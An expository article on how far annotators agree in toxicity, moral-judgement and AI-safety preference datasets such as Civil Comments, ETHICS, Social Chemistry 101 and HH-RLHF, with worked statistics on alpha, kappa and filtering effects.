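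The comparison slightly favors the classifier. A lone annotator can only answer yes or no, so comments that get the same answer are tied, whereas the classifier gives almost every comment its own score. A lone annotator's AUC is the average of the share of comments they flag among those the majority called attacks and the share they pass among the rest. Someone who flagged 80% of the attacks and passed 97% of the other comments would get 88.5.

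The same labels can have an alpha of 0.45 and an AUC of 98.5 because averaging cancels much of the disagreement. If single labels have reliability $\alpha$, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ labels as

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

For ten labels with an alpha of 0.45, this gives 0.89. Preference pairs with a single label get no such benefit.

Agreement among ten annotators still reflects only the view of the Crowdflower pool. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about these people and warned that the annotators' idea of a personal attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's.

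When attacks are rare, a classifier with a high AUC can also flag many comments wrongly. To count attacks, the researchers converted the classifier's scores to yes-or-no labels with a cutoff of 0.425. At that cutoff, 37% of the comments it flagged were not attacks by majority vote, and it missed 37% of the comments that were attacks. The researchers chose the cutoff so that these errors would cancel out, which made the total about right even though many individual labels were wrong.

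That was good enough for measuring attacks across the whole site. For example, the researchers found that 3.1% of comments by unregistered users in 2015 were attacks, compared with 0.5% for registered users. But errors don't cancel out for a moderator deciding whether to remove one comment.

Soft labels did better than majority labels for all four types of classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues tried. For the best one, a small neural network that used short sequences of characters, soft labels raised AUC from 95.90 to 96.59. The other three gained between 0.06 and 0.93 points. These improvements are small, but they need no extra labelling once several people have labelled each comment.

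### Civil Comments

Jigsaw's second contest used about 2 million reader comments from around 50 English-language news sites. Annotators chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". A comment was toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. In the published labels, "hard to say" counts as not toxic. According to documentation from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, annotators could not see the comment that the author was replying to.

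Some comments are hard to judge. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who congratulates another reader on a "great 'zinger'" and calls them an amusing fellow. One annotator could reasonably take this as harassment and another as harmless sarcasm.

Published accounts differ on how many people judged each comment. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* gives a minimum of ten, but Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, found that only about 388,000 comments, roughly a fifth, had ten or more. They report 8,899 annotators in all. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, which covered the release of the individual labels, gives a range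 of 3 to 10, with thousands for some comments.

Jigsaw sent the comments with the most uncertain labels to more annotators, so that fifth is not typical of the rest. Among comments with at least ten annotators, 38.5% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of all comments. For most comments in this group, between 20% and 40% of annotators disagreed with the majority. Keeping only comments with ten or more labels to improve quality therefore selects the most disputed part of the data.

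TensorFlow's documentation gives no agreement figure, but Dutta and colleagues calculated one from the individual labels on 25,500 comments, using five randomly chosen annotators for each. Alpha for toxicity was 0.136. If between 8% and 20% of all labels were toxic, a second annotator would have agreed with only a fifth to a third of those toxic labels. The average of ten such labels would have a reliability of only 0.61.

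This sample doesn't represent the whole dataset. Two thirds of the comments concern LGBTQ or African American people, because another team had selected them for a study of how annotators' identities affect their labels. Arguments about identity may split annotators more than others do. But the choice of comments can't be the only reason for the low alpha, because alpha was 0.240 when five people from that study's control group labelled the same comments.

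Experienced annotators didn't agree much either. Dutta and colleagues recruited ten who were used to labelling subjective material and gave them 50 of the comments, chosen to cover different levels of disagreement. Alpha was 0.269 for the six with at least five years' experience and 0.400 for the four with one year. With so few people and comments, the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Both groups agreed far more about profanity, with alphas of 0.586 and 0.813, presumably because recognising a swear word is easier than predicting whether a remark will drive people away.

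### Scoring classifiers against individual annotators

The best contest models reached a high AUC of about 95 on Civil Comments, but this score doesn't account for disagreement among annotators. It compares a model's predictions with one aggregated label per comment, so a prediction that matches six annotators and contradicts four is not penalized. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) recalculated such scores against the opinions of individual annotators.

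To do that, they had to separate opinions from slips. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would choose most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. Civil Comments contains 100,696 labels from people who saw a comment more than once. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability $p$, two of their labels for the same comment will differ with probability

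$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

On comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes $p$ about 0.18. The average $p$ across the dataset was 0.12.

The next step corrects the vote on each comment. If a share $q$ of annotators chose "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

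$$q^* = \frac{q-p}{1-2p}$$

Correcting a six-to-four vote with $p = 0.176$ gives a split of about 65 to 35, so most of the minority appear to have meant their votes. Gordon and colleagues then sampled ten primary labels per comment from the corrected shares and scored the classifier against each one.

A popular model design from the contest had an AUC of 97.3 against majority labels but only 72.6 against primary labels. A classifier that always gave the majority verdict would get 73.4 against primary labels, so predicting majorities better could improve that second score very little. When an individual's primary label was "toxic", the majority verdict was also "toxic" only 49% of the time.

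The method produces large drops only on some tasks. When annotators chose the meaning of a word in a sentence, the majority answer matched 99.7% of individual primary labels.

An AUC of 73.4 is the best that a classifier giving yes-or-no verdicts could achieve on Civil Comments, though Gordon and colleagues treat it as the limit for any classifier. A model that predicted the share of annotators who would object could get a higher AUC, because it could rank a comment that 40% found toxic above one that nobody did. Gordon and colleagues concentrate on verdicts because a website eventually has to remove a comment or leave it up.

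Their correction for slips is probably also too small. In 2,662 cases, an annotator had judged the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could take that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction closed only 36% of the gap between the AUC from single labels and the AUC from these primary labels. On the full dataset, the majority verdict has an AUC of 69.7 without the correction and 73.4 with it. If the correction fell short by the same proportion there, the true figure would be about 80. An alternative estimate of slips, based on patterns in how annotators vote, gives 80.6. All these estimates are well below a perfect score, but a range of 73 to 81 is a fairer summary than 73.4 alone.

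People outside the original annotator pool also disagree with toxicity classifiers more than the usual performance scores suggest. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed that content was toxic when the Perspective classifier rated it 90% likely to be toxic.

### How the question affects agreement

Wikipedia and Civil Comments differ in their comments and annotators too, so comparing them doesn't easily show how much the question annotators are asked matters. The Unhealthy Comments Corpus makes the comparison easier. For *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) took about 44,000 random comments from the website of Canada's *Globe and Mail* newspaper. Annotators said whether each comment had a place in a healthy online conversation, and whether it had any of six qualities such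 as hostility or sarcasm.

The table puts their results beside those for the other two datasets. The share of positive labels refers to aggregated labels.

| Dataset | What annotators looked for | Annotators per comment | Positive labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Personal attack or harassment | At least 10 | 11.7% | 0.45 |
| Civil Comments, 25,500 comments | Toxicity | 5, drawn at random | – | 0.136 |
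| Civil Comments, 50 comments | Toxicity | 6 with 5 or more years' experience | – | 0.269 |
| Civil Comments, same 50 comments | Toxicity | 4 with one year's experience | – | 0.400 |
| Unhealthy Comments | Intent to insult, antagonise, provoke or troll | 3 to 5 | 4.7% | 0.39 |
| Unhealthy Comments | Condescending or patronising | 3 to 5 | 5.5% | 0.36 |
| Unhealthy Comments | Needlessly hostile | 3 to 5 | 2.5% | 0.36 |
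| Unhealthy Comments | Unfair generalisation about a group | 3 to 5 | 2.0% | 0.35 |
| Unhealthy Comments | Sarcastic | 3 to 5 | 4.3% | 0.34 |
| Unhealthy Comments | Dismissive | 3 to 5 | 3.1% | 0.31 |
| Unhealthy Comments | No place in a healthy conversation | 3 to 5 | 7.5% | 0.26 |

The question about healthy conversation is the broadest in the corpus and has the lowest alpha. Its vagueness is a more likely cause than label rarity, and Price and colleagues also considered it more open-ended than the other questions. Rare labels tend to lower alpha, but "unhealthy" is the most common of the seven labels, so rarity can't explain the result. However, annotators were screened less strictly on this question, which may account for part of the difference.

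In pilot tests, precise and comprehensive definitions of each quality didn't make annotators more likely to agree. The best results came from relying mostly on annotators' own understanding of words such as "dismissive" and adding a short explanation where the pilots had shown confusion. For instance, some annotators had been marking all humour as sarcasm or treating polite disagreement as dismissive.

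The labelling procedure affected these alphas in two opposing ways. Price and colleagues began with three annotators per comment and added up to two more if the first three disagreed. Alpha gives more weight to a comment with five labels than to one with three, so the extra labels on disputed comments probably lowered it. Screening the annotators raised it. One in every seven comments was a test with a known answer, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy fell to 78% or lower and discarded all their earlier labels. Alpha rose steadily as they applied stricter thresholds.

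The stricter thresholds may have removed careless annotators, annotators with unusual opinions, or both. Price and colleagues tried to avoid excluding people for their opinions by using only clear-cut test comments. Carelessness certainly played some part, since annotators spent an average of 12 to 13 seconds on each comment and its questionnaire. One comment that called someone ignorant and added an obscenity was labeled "not needlessly hostile".

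The researchers also repeated Wulczyn and colleagues' test with a single annotator, whose AUC ranged from 62 for "unhealthy" to 76 for "hostile", compared with 88.5 for personal attacks on Wikipedia. The gap is partly due to each verdict coming from two to four people instead of ten. BERT, a language model they trained on the labels, did better than the single annotator on every label except sarcasm, where it scored 64 and the annotator scored 72.

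Sarcasm often depends on shared assumptions. The annotators labeled the comment "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!" as sarcastic, with a confidence of 72%. None of them lived in either country, because Price and colleagues had recruited from ten other countries to get people comfortable in English. Readers in Iran or Turkey might take the comment differently.

### Figures that don't compare

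Some published agreement figures are much higher because they are not corrected for chance. Gordon and colleagues describe a hate-speech dataset of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. Only 5% of the tweets were labeled hate speech by a majority of annotators, and 1.3% by all of them. So the annotators were unanimous on only about a quarter of the tweets that the majority considered hateful, and the 92% comes largely from tweets that hardly anyone would flag.

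Figures can also change when later papers repeat them. Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations*, list the alpha for "healthy" as not reported, although Price and colleagues give 0.26 for the same question under the name "unhealthy". Dutta and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.5 for toxicity labels on Wikipedia comments, crediting a 2017 paper by Binns and colleagues. That figure doesn't correct or contradict the 0.45 for personal attacks, because the labels are different.

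For a later contest, Jigsaw asked annotators which of two comments was more toxic, instead of whether a single comment was toxic. These comparisons have the same format as preference pairs. Each entry's score was its average agreement with the annotators. Comparing comments removes disagreement that comes only from differences in strictness, because a strict annotator and a lenient one can still choose the same comment. They may still disagree about whether a crude insult is worse than a polite slur, and when they do, no entry can agree with both of them.

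## Agreement on moral judgements

The Wikipedia and Unhealthy Comments datasets report alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, two of the best-known collections of moral judgements about everyday situations, report no chance-corrected measure, but both include something that a hurried reader could mistake for one. Social Chemistry 101 has a field called "agreement", which holds annotators' guesses about what other people think, and ETHICS has rules for deleting items on which annotators disagreed.

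### Guesses about agreement

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave annotators 104,000 one-line situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories. The annotators wrote 292,000 rules of thumb that the situations brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Annotators then filled in a form about each rule, usually one that someone else had written.

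One question on the form was how good or bad the action is, with five answers from "very bad" to "very good". Annotators had to record the judgement expressed in the rule, not their own. Someone who saw nothing wrong with running a blender at 5am still had to mark it as bad. Agreement on this question would therefore show only that annotators had understood the rule in the same way.

Annotators could register their doubts in the "agreement" field, which asked what portion of people would probably agree with the rule. The five answers ran from under 1% to over 90%. Nobody polled the people in question, so "75–90%" is one annotator's estimate. The estimate probably also carries some of the annotator's own opinion, since people often overestimate how many others share their views, as Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*

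Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, list five annotators' answers about how widely people believe the rule that it's okay to have an abortion. Three called the rule controversial, one said people occasionally believe it, and one called it a common belief. These answers don't show what the annotators themselves think about abortion. Only 30% of the pairs of answers match, even though Forbes and colleagues use nearly the same rule as their example of a controversial one.

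Most of the rules have labels from only one annotator, so agreement on them cannot be calculated. The exception is a set of 400 rules with 50 annotators each, which Forbes and colleagues used to look for demographic effects. For the same rule, women guessed that more people would agree than men did. Guesses were also higher among annotators who lived in cities, in larger households or in states that vote Democratic. The largest coefficient was 0.104, for gender, on a related question about how many people would share the rule's verdict on the action. If the regression used the five-step scale unchanged, women's guesses on that question were only about a fifth of a step higher than men's.

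Demographics made even less difference to the transcribed verdicts, as one would expect if annotators were mostly copying. Only education had a significant effect, with a coefficient of 0.025. (The paper's text adds women and younger annotators, but its table marks both effects as not significant.)

Galarnyk and colleagues later calculated an alpha of −0.032 for the guesses about the 400 rules, slightly worse than chance. Alpha can't go below about −0.02 with 50 labels per rule, so the calculation must have used fewer labels or contained a mistake. Alpha is lowest when every rule gets the same mix of answers. If 25 annotators choose one answer and 25 another, each annotator agrees with 24 others and disagrees with 25. Agreement is then 49%, compared with 50% by chance, which gives an alpha of −1/49, or about −0.02.

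The true value may still be low. Forbes and colleagues asked for the basics of good conduct, as one might explain them to a five-year-old, so most rules should get guesses near the top of the scale, and alpha falls when the items hardly differ. But the human figure has to be correct, because Galarnyk and colleagues compare it with the alpha among 11 language models, which was between 0.11 and 0.16, and suggest that models may represent a narrower range of views than people do.

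Wan and colleagues used a model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a rule. Its mean squared error was 0.056 from the text alone and 0.009 when they added the demographics of one annotator at a time. Adding them this way also turned each rule into several training examples, and this repetition is a likelier explanation for the improvement than the demographics themselves. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have helped. When they listed all of a rule's annotators together, which supplies the same demographic information, the error was at least 0.065.

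### How ETHICS removes disagreement

In *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five tasks, to cover moral questions with clear answers. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and treated "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. Annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples. Other annotators relabelled them, and the researchers discarded examples with too little agreement.

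| Task | Question | Who judged each item | Condition for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality, short cases | Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | 5 annotators | At least 4 agreed |
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for unequal treatment, or for saying someone deserves something? | 5 annotators | At least 4 agreed |
| Deontology | Is this a reasonable excuse, or a reasonable duty for someone in this role? | 5 annotators | At least 4 agreed |
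| Virtue ethics | Does the person show this character trait? | 3 annotators | All 3 agreed |
| Utilitarianism | Which situation is more pleasant for the person in it? | 7 annotators | A majority confirmed the writer's ranking |
| Commonsense morality, long cases | Was the person who posted this story in the wrong? | Reddit users, at least 100 votes | At least 95% of votes agreed |

These conditions don't measure how far people agreed. At least 4 out of 5 annotators agreed on every short commonsense item in the dataset because the researchers deleted the others, and that would be true whether they had deleted 5% of the candidates or 60%. To learn how far people agreed, a reader needs to know how many items each filter removed.

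### What a filter lets through

An item that divides people evenly still has a 37.5% chance of passing a filter that requires at least four of five annotators to agree. If each annotator is as likely to answer "wrong" as "not wrong", the five can answer in 32 equally likely ways. They are unanimous in 2 of these and split four to one in 10, so the item passes in 12 of the 32. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether the agreeing answers also had to match the label that the writer intended. If they had to match, the chance is 18.75%.

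More generally, if a share $p$ of people would call the action wrong, the probability of passing is

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + (1-p)^5 + 5(1-p)^4p$$

For an item on which people split 70 to 30, this is 56%. About one in 18 of such items that pass will be labelled with the minority's answer.

The table compares the filters. The last column is for the case where the writer's ranking is the more popular one and covers only two situations.

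| How people would split | 4 of 5 agree | 3 of 3 agree | Majority of 7 confirms the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 70 to 30 | 56% | 37% | 87% |
| 90 to 10 | 92% | 73% | 99.7% |

A four-of-five filter removes many disputed items but lets others through. The utilitarian filter is much weaker, because seven people choosing between two situations always produce a majority. The three-of-three filter is strict enough to remove a quarter of the items on which 90% of people agree.

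The filter for the long Reddit cases looks far stricter. If 100 people voted independently on an evenly split case, there would be practically no chance of 95 choosing the same verdict. But Reddit votes aren't independent. Hendrycks and colleagues counted the upvotes on each comment that gave a clear verdict, and users can see which comments are already popular before they vote, so some of the 95% could be people following the crowd. Users may also upvote a comment because it's funny.

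Filtering also distorts any agreement figure that researchers later calculate from the same labels. In the extreme case, annotators choose between two labels by tossing a coin. Among the items that pass a four-of-five filter, one in six has five matching labels and the rest have four, so raw agreement is 67%. If the two labels are equally common, kappa is 0.33, even though the labels are random. With a three-of-three filter, kappa is 1.

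Real data would mix items with different levels of agreement. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 candidate items, and people would split 95 to 5 on 600 of them, 70 to 30 on 300, and evenly on 100. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same for any mixture. Half of the labels are "wrong", so chance agreement is 50%.

| Items and labels used | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
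| All candidates, before filtering | 1,000 | 77% | 0.53 |
| Items that pass, labelled by new annotators | 792 | 82% | 0.63 |
| Items that pass, with the labels that selected them | 792 | 86% | 0.73 |

The filter makes the dataset more reliable, but about half of the apparent gain comes from using the same labels to filter the items and to measure agreement. The remaining items passed partly by chance, so new annotators would agree on them less. On about a quarter of these items, at least 30% of people would still disagree with the majority. To measure agreement on a filtered dataset accurately, researchers need new annotators, and they should also report the figure for the unfiltered items.

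### Second opinions on ETHICS

For one task, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten new English-speaking annotators in India label each short commonsense item in the test set. The majority verdict matched the dataset's label on 93.9% of items. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings rather than cultural differences.

The 93.9% figure is high partly because it compares the majority vote of ten annotators with labels that had already passed a filter. It doesn't measure agreement between one person in India and one in the United States. Individual annotators could have matched the labels much less often. If each of the ten independently had a 74% chance of matching any given label, their majority would still match about 94% of the time. The 74% is only an illustration, because real annotators don't make independent mistakes at a constant rate.

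For *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of the utilitarian, deontology and virtue tasks. They disagreed with 19% of the utilitarian labels, though with a sample of 100, the share for the whole task could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The dataset lists the supposedly more pleasant situation first, so unless they shuffled the pairs, they knew the expected answer. If anything, that would have made them disagree less.

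They argue that their training makes their labels more expert than the crowd's. This is doubtful for the utilitarian items, because Hendrycks and colleagues had asked annotators to take the view of a typical person in the United States, and a philosopher has no special knowledge of what such a person finds pleasant. Whoever is right, 19% is a lot of disagreement for a dataset of supposedly clear cases. In one pair, the narrator learns they have cancer either on a birthday or at a wedding, and ETHICS labels the birthday as more pleasant. Most people would probably agree, but it is hard to call the other answer a mistake.

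The philosophers also found that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontology items lacked the context needed to answer them properly. Another 18% of the deontology items tested no ethical reasoning, because knowing what is physically possible was enough to answer them. Annotators would easily agree on such items, but their agreement would have nothing to do with morality. More broadly, the philosophers questioned the validity of the utilitarianism task. Utilitarianism is not just a theory of pleasantness, so even perfect labels would measure something narrower than the task's name suggests.

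Doubtful labels probably matter most in Hendrycks and colleagues' Hard Test set. To build it, they trained two small models on part of the data and kept the items on which the models did worst. Models do badly on subtle cases and also on simple cases with the wrong label, so the procedure tends to collect both. After removing the hardest items, they put the ordinary test set through another round of consensus checks. The best average score in 2020 was 71% on the ordinary test set and 48% on the Hard Test set, and some of that gap may come from mistaken labels.

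### Agreement on unfiltered dilemmas

A small relabelling exercise gives a better idea of how far people agree on moral questions when disputed ones are kept. For *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) adapted 100 everyday dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas dataset, and three annotators answered several questions about each. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a close friend and colleague bullying students, and can report it or stay silent.

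Annotators chose the better action twice, before and after reading about the bad consequences of each option. They also recorded which option was better for one person in the story, here the bullying friend, and whether the words describing that person were positive, negative or neutral.

| Question | Raw agreement between pairs of annotators | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is preferable, before reading the consequences? | 65–68% | 0.32 |
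| Which action is preferable, after reading them? | 66–69% | 0.36 |
| Is the person described positively, negatively or neutrally? | 83–89% | 0.71 |
| Which option benefits that person? | 94–98% | 0.92 |

Shafiei and colleagues describe the agreement about actions as "moderate", but it is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Because there were three annotators and two options, the raw figures can also be used to calculate how often all three agreed. They were unanimous on 49 of the 100 dilemmas before reading the consequences and on 52 afterwards, compared with 94 for the question about who benefits. If they had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on about 25.

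Keeping only the dilemmas on which all three annotators agreed about the right action would therefore have removed 48 dilemmas and raised the reported kappa from 0.36 to 1, with no change in the annotators' judgements.

Telling annotators what would happen raised agreement only from 0.32 to 0.36, a smaller change than one might expect from choosing another 100 dilemmas. So the annotators did not disagree mainly because they imagined different outcomes. They seem to have weighed the same outcomes differently, or to have needed details that neither the dilemma nor the consequences supplied. All three pairs of annotators have similar kappas, from 0.33 to 0.38, so the low agreement does not seem to come from one of the three having unusual views.

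Other researchers have also kept disputed items in their datasets. In Scruples, whose individual votes Wan and colleagues used, five annotators judged which of two unrelated actions was less ethical. In one example, the first action was refusing to answer a survey on a shop's card reader, and the second was telling a boyfriend that he can't dictate who hears about the narrator's abortion. Four annotators thought the second was less ethical and one chose the first. A majority vote would turn this into a plain preference pair, like the ones used to train reward models. The individual votes show that only six of the ten possible pairings of annotators (60%) agreed on this example.

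The MoralChoice dataset, from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023), sorts its scenarios by difficulty. It has 687 in which one action is clearly preferable, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither is, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. Both groups have labels for the moral rules that each action breaks. Including the hard cases avoids a problem with ETHICS, where a model's score covers only the cases that passed the filter. Researchers using MoralChoice can check separately whether a model gets the easy cases right and whether it is suitably unsure about the hard ones.

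### Finding the moral theme of a tweet

Annotators also disagree when they only have to identify a moral theme, not decide who is right. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Its labels come from a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Twenty-three trained annotators marked which of these each tweet expressed, and whether as a virtue or a vice. Most tweets have labels from three or four annotators.

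Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) report in *Learning Moral Diversity* that alpha for these labels is low to moderate, and lowest for authority, loyalty and purity. They take this as a sign that these three are more subjective. This fits earlier research, which found that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness but that support for the other three is narrower.

Rarity could also explain some of this pattern. Care and fairness labels make up 20% and 19% of the annotations, but authority and loyalty labels make up only 14% each, and purity labels 9%. Alpha tends to be lower for rare labels, so the alpha values alone can't show that purity is more subjective than care.

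Ren and colleagues also trained two models to predict labels, one from a tweet's text alone and the other from the text and the annotator's identity. Adding the annotator's identity raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed labels and false ones, from 62.6 to 72.8. It would have helped much less if the disagreement had come from careless slips. The gains were largest for purity (16.6 points) and authority (14.0), as the subjectivity explanation predicts. Loyalty fits that explanation less well, with a gain of 7.9 points, about the same as for care.

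A much simpler version of the model, which gave each annotator only a fixed tendency to apply or withhold each label, captured about two fifths of the average gain. So part of the disagreement in this corpus comes from some annotators applying a moral label more readily than others, regardless of the tweet.

### What the easier questions have in common

Annotators agreed most in DailyDilemmas when they had to consider only one person's interests. For example, a bullying teacher clearly benefits if nobody reports the bullying. To decide whether a friend should report it, an annotator has to weigh the students' welfare against loyalty and the risk of losing the friendship, with no guidance from the text on how much each should count. Agreement is also fairly high on questions about a feature of the text itself. Annotators had a kappa of 0.71 on whether a person's description was positive, and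 in the Civil Comments experiment they agreed far more about profanity than about toxicity.

Even when the question is narrow, people agree less if the answers are close. The utilitarian items in ETHICS also concern one person's interests, but the two philosophers rejected 19% of the labels. In DailyDilemmas, the two options usually have opposite effects on the person, while annotators of some ETHICS pairs had to compare two almost identical misfortunes.

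Replacing a hard moral question with an easy one could give dataset builders high agreement but teach a reward model the wrong behaviour. According to Shafiei and colleagues, the person described plays a bad role in 64 of the 100 dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, and the right action is not the one that benefits them. A reward model trained on labels for which action benefits that person would learn to favour actions such as covering up for a bully, even though agreement on the labels is excellent. Shafiei and colleagues use the labels to test whether a model's decisions turn against people from certain groups, which doesn't require knowing which action is right.

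Easier questions are safer as supplements to moral judgements than as replacements. Separate labels for who benefits, who is harmed and whether someone breaks a promise would show where two annotators disagree. They might agree on all the facts of a case and differ only on whether loyalty matters more than honesty. But the disagreement returns when someone has to combine the answers into a verdict.

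### From moral labels to behaviour

Researchers mostly use moral datasets as tests, but the utilitarian task in ETHICS has a direct link to reward models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models to give each situation a utility, a single number for how pleasant it is, using the same loss that developers use for reward models. This makes them reward models for pleasantness. One model gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2 and winning $101,000 a utility of 14.9. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident involving the narrator. A model can learn such rankings even if no annotator holds them, because the labels cover only a limited set of comparisons and the model has to infer the rest.

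In their 2021 Jiminy Cricket experiments, Hendrycks and other researchers later used the ETHICS commonsense labels to influence an agent learning to play text adventure games, in which players type commands and can steal from or attack other characters. A model trained on the labels checked each action the agent considered. If the model classed the action as immoral, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the agent's estimate of the action's value. The agent then behaved less immorally, as measured by the researchers' own annotations of the games.

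In a system like this, the way people labelled and filtered the original data affects which actions the agent takes. Annotators marked actions that were *clearly* wrong, so the other label covers everything from kind acts to doubtful ones, and a doubtful action may get no penalty. The filter also removed most of the cases on which people disagree, but the agent can still encounter such cases, and the model has to class each one as clearly wrong or not.

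Hendrycks and colleagues found that models trained on the filtered labels, which cover only clear-cut cases, did not reliably recognise disputed ones. They took about 1,000 Reddit stories on which the votes had split roughly evenly and checked whether each model was less certain about these than about the clear-cut stories. Three models scored 56, 58 and 69 on the AUC scale, where guessing scores 50. These are small models from 2020, and current ones may well do better.

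The models' verdicts could also depend on irrelevant details. One model gave a 55% probability that the narrator was clearly in the wrong for advising a woman named Lauren to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". When the researchers changed her name to Ruth, the probability fell to 46%. A 50% cutoff would therefore penalise an agent for giving this advice to Lauren but not to Ruth.

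## Agreement on the safety of model outputs

Anthropic trained reward models directly on HH-RLHF, its dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers. Bai and colleagues report that the company's researchers and its annotators picked the same answer in these comparisons about 63% of the time. This figure does not measure how often two annotators agree about harm.

### The 63% figure for HH-RLHF

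Anthropic recruited annotators in the United States through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, and hired freelancers through Upwork. About 20 of the Mechanical Turk annotators did most of the work. The researchers decided whom to keep mainly by reading annotators' conversations with the chatbot, and favored sophisticated and varied writing. They didn't select annotators for agreeing with others about harm. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

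They measured agreement only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons, and called the result poor compared with similar projects. If the two answers appeared in random order, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

This leaves open how often the annotators agreed with each other. For choices between two answers, the kappa between two groups has a limit that depends on the kappas within them:

$$\kappa_{AB} \le \sqrt{\kappa_A\,\kappa_B}$$

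If the researchers always agreed among themselves ($\kappa_B = 1$), the annotators' kappa must be at least $0.26^2$, or about 0.07, which is a raw agreement of 53%. The annotators could also have always agreed with each other but judged harm differently from the researchers. The published figure is therefore consistent with raw agreement among annotators anywhere from 53% to 100%.

The 320 comparisons also mix two tasks, picking the more helpful answer and picking the more harmful one. Harm comparisons make up about 44,000 of the 140,000 from which the test set comes, so about 100 of the 320 concerned harm if the researchers sampled at random. An overall agreement of 63% could come from 60% on helpfulness and 70% on harm, or from 70% on helpfulness and 48% on harm.

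Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample is unusual, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. If so, agreement across the whole dataset is probably higher than 63%. But the researchers had already dropped the comparisons on which annotators' preferences were weakest, and keeping those would probably have lowered agreement.

### What the annotators chose between

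Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a tenth of the harm comparisons, about 4,200, by reading the answers annotators had preferred as less harmful. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, the chatbot failed, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The other 43.7% were harmful, and annotators preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

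These results help explain low agreement. When both answers are harmful, an annotator might have to decide whether a racist joke is worse than advice on shoplifting, and Anthropic deliberately gave no definition of harm to settle the question. Annotators would probably agree more easily when one answer is toxic and the other is gibberish. But training on those labels teaches a reward model to prefer gibberish, so high agreement on such pairs would not be reassuring.

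The audit has its own weaknesses. The auditors did the labelling themselves, and their three categories have no obvious place for an ordinary answer to an innocent question. Some annotators asked about violent crimes, but some of the questions were innocent, such as what the chatbot would write with alphabet soup.

For *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic also built a test set of 500 harm comparisons on which four independent annotators had all chosen the same answer. As with the filtered items in ETHICS, agreement on this set is perfect because the comparisons were selected for it. If two annotators would typically agree on 63% of comparisons, only about a third of them would pass such a filter. A reward model could do very well on these 500 and still choose almost at random on the comparisons that were filtered out.

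### Preference pairs at OpenAI and Peking University

InstructGPT's figures are higher, and they do compare annotators with each other. The people who labelled its training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, who labelled none of it, agreed on 77.3%. If ties were not allowed, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.45 and 0.55. The second group agreed more even though OpenAI had screened only the first for sensitivity to different people's preferences and skill at spotting harmful text.

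However, these annotators were choosing the better answer overall. Most of the prompts were ordinary customer requests, such as writing a story, and when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the training instructions put helpfulness first. Their 73% agreement on this task is no evidence that people would agree at the same rate about which of two answers is more harmful.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness in *BeaverTails*. They hired more than 70 college-educated annotators to judge a small language model's answers to provocative questions. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. For example, clear instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness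 and low for harmlessness.

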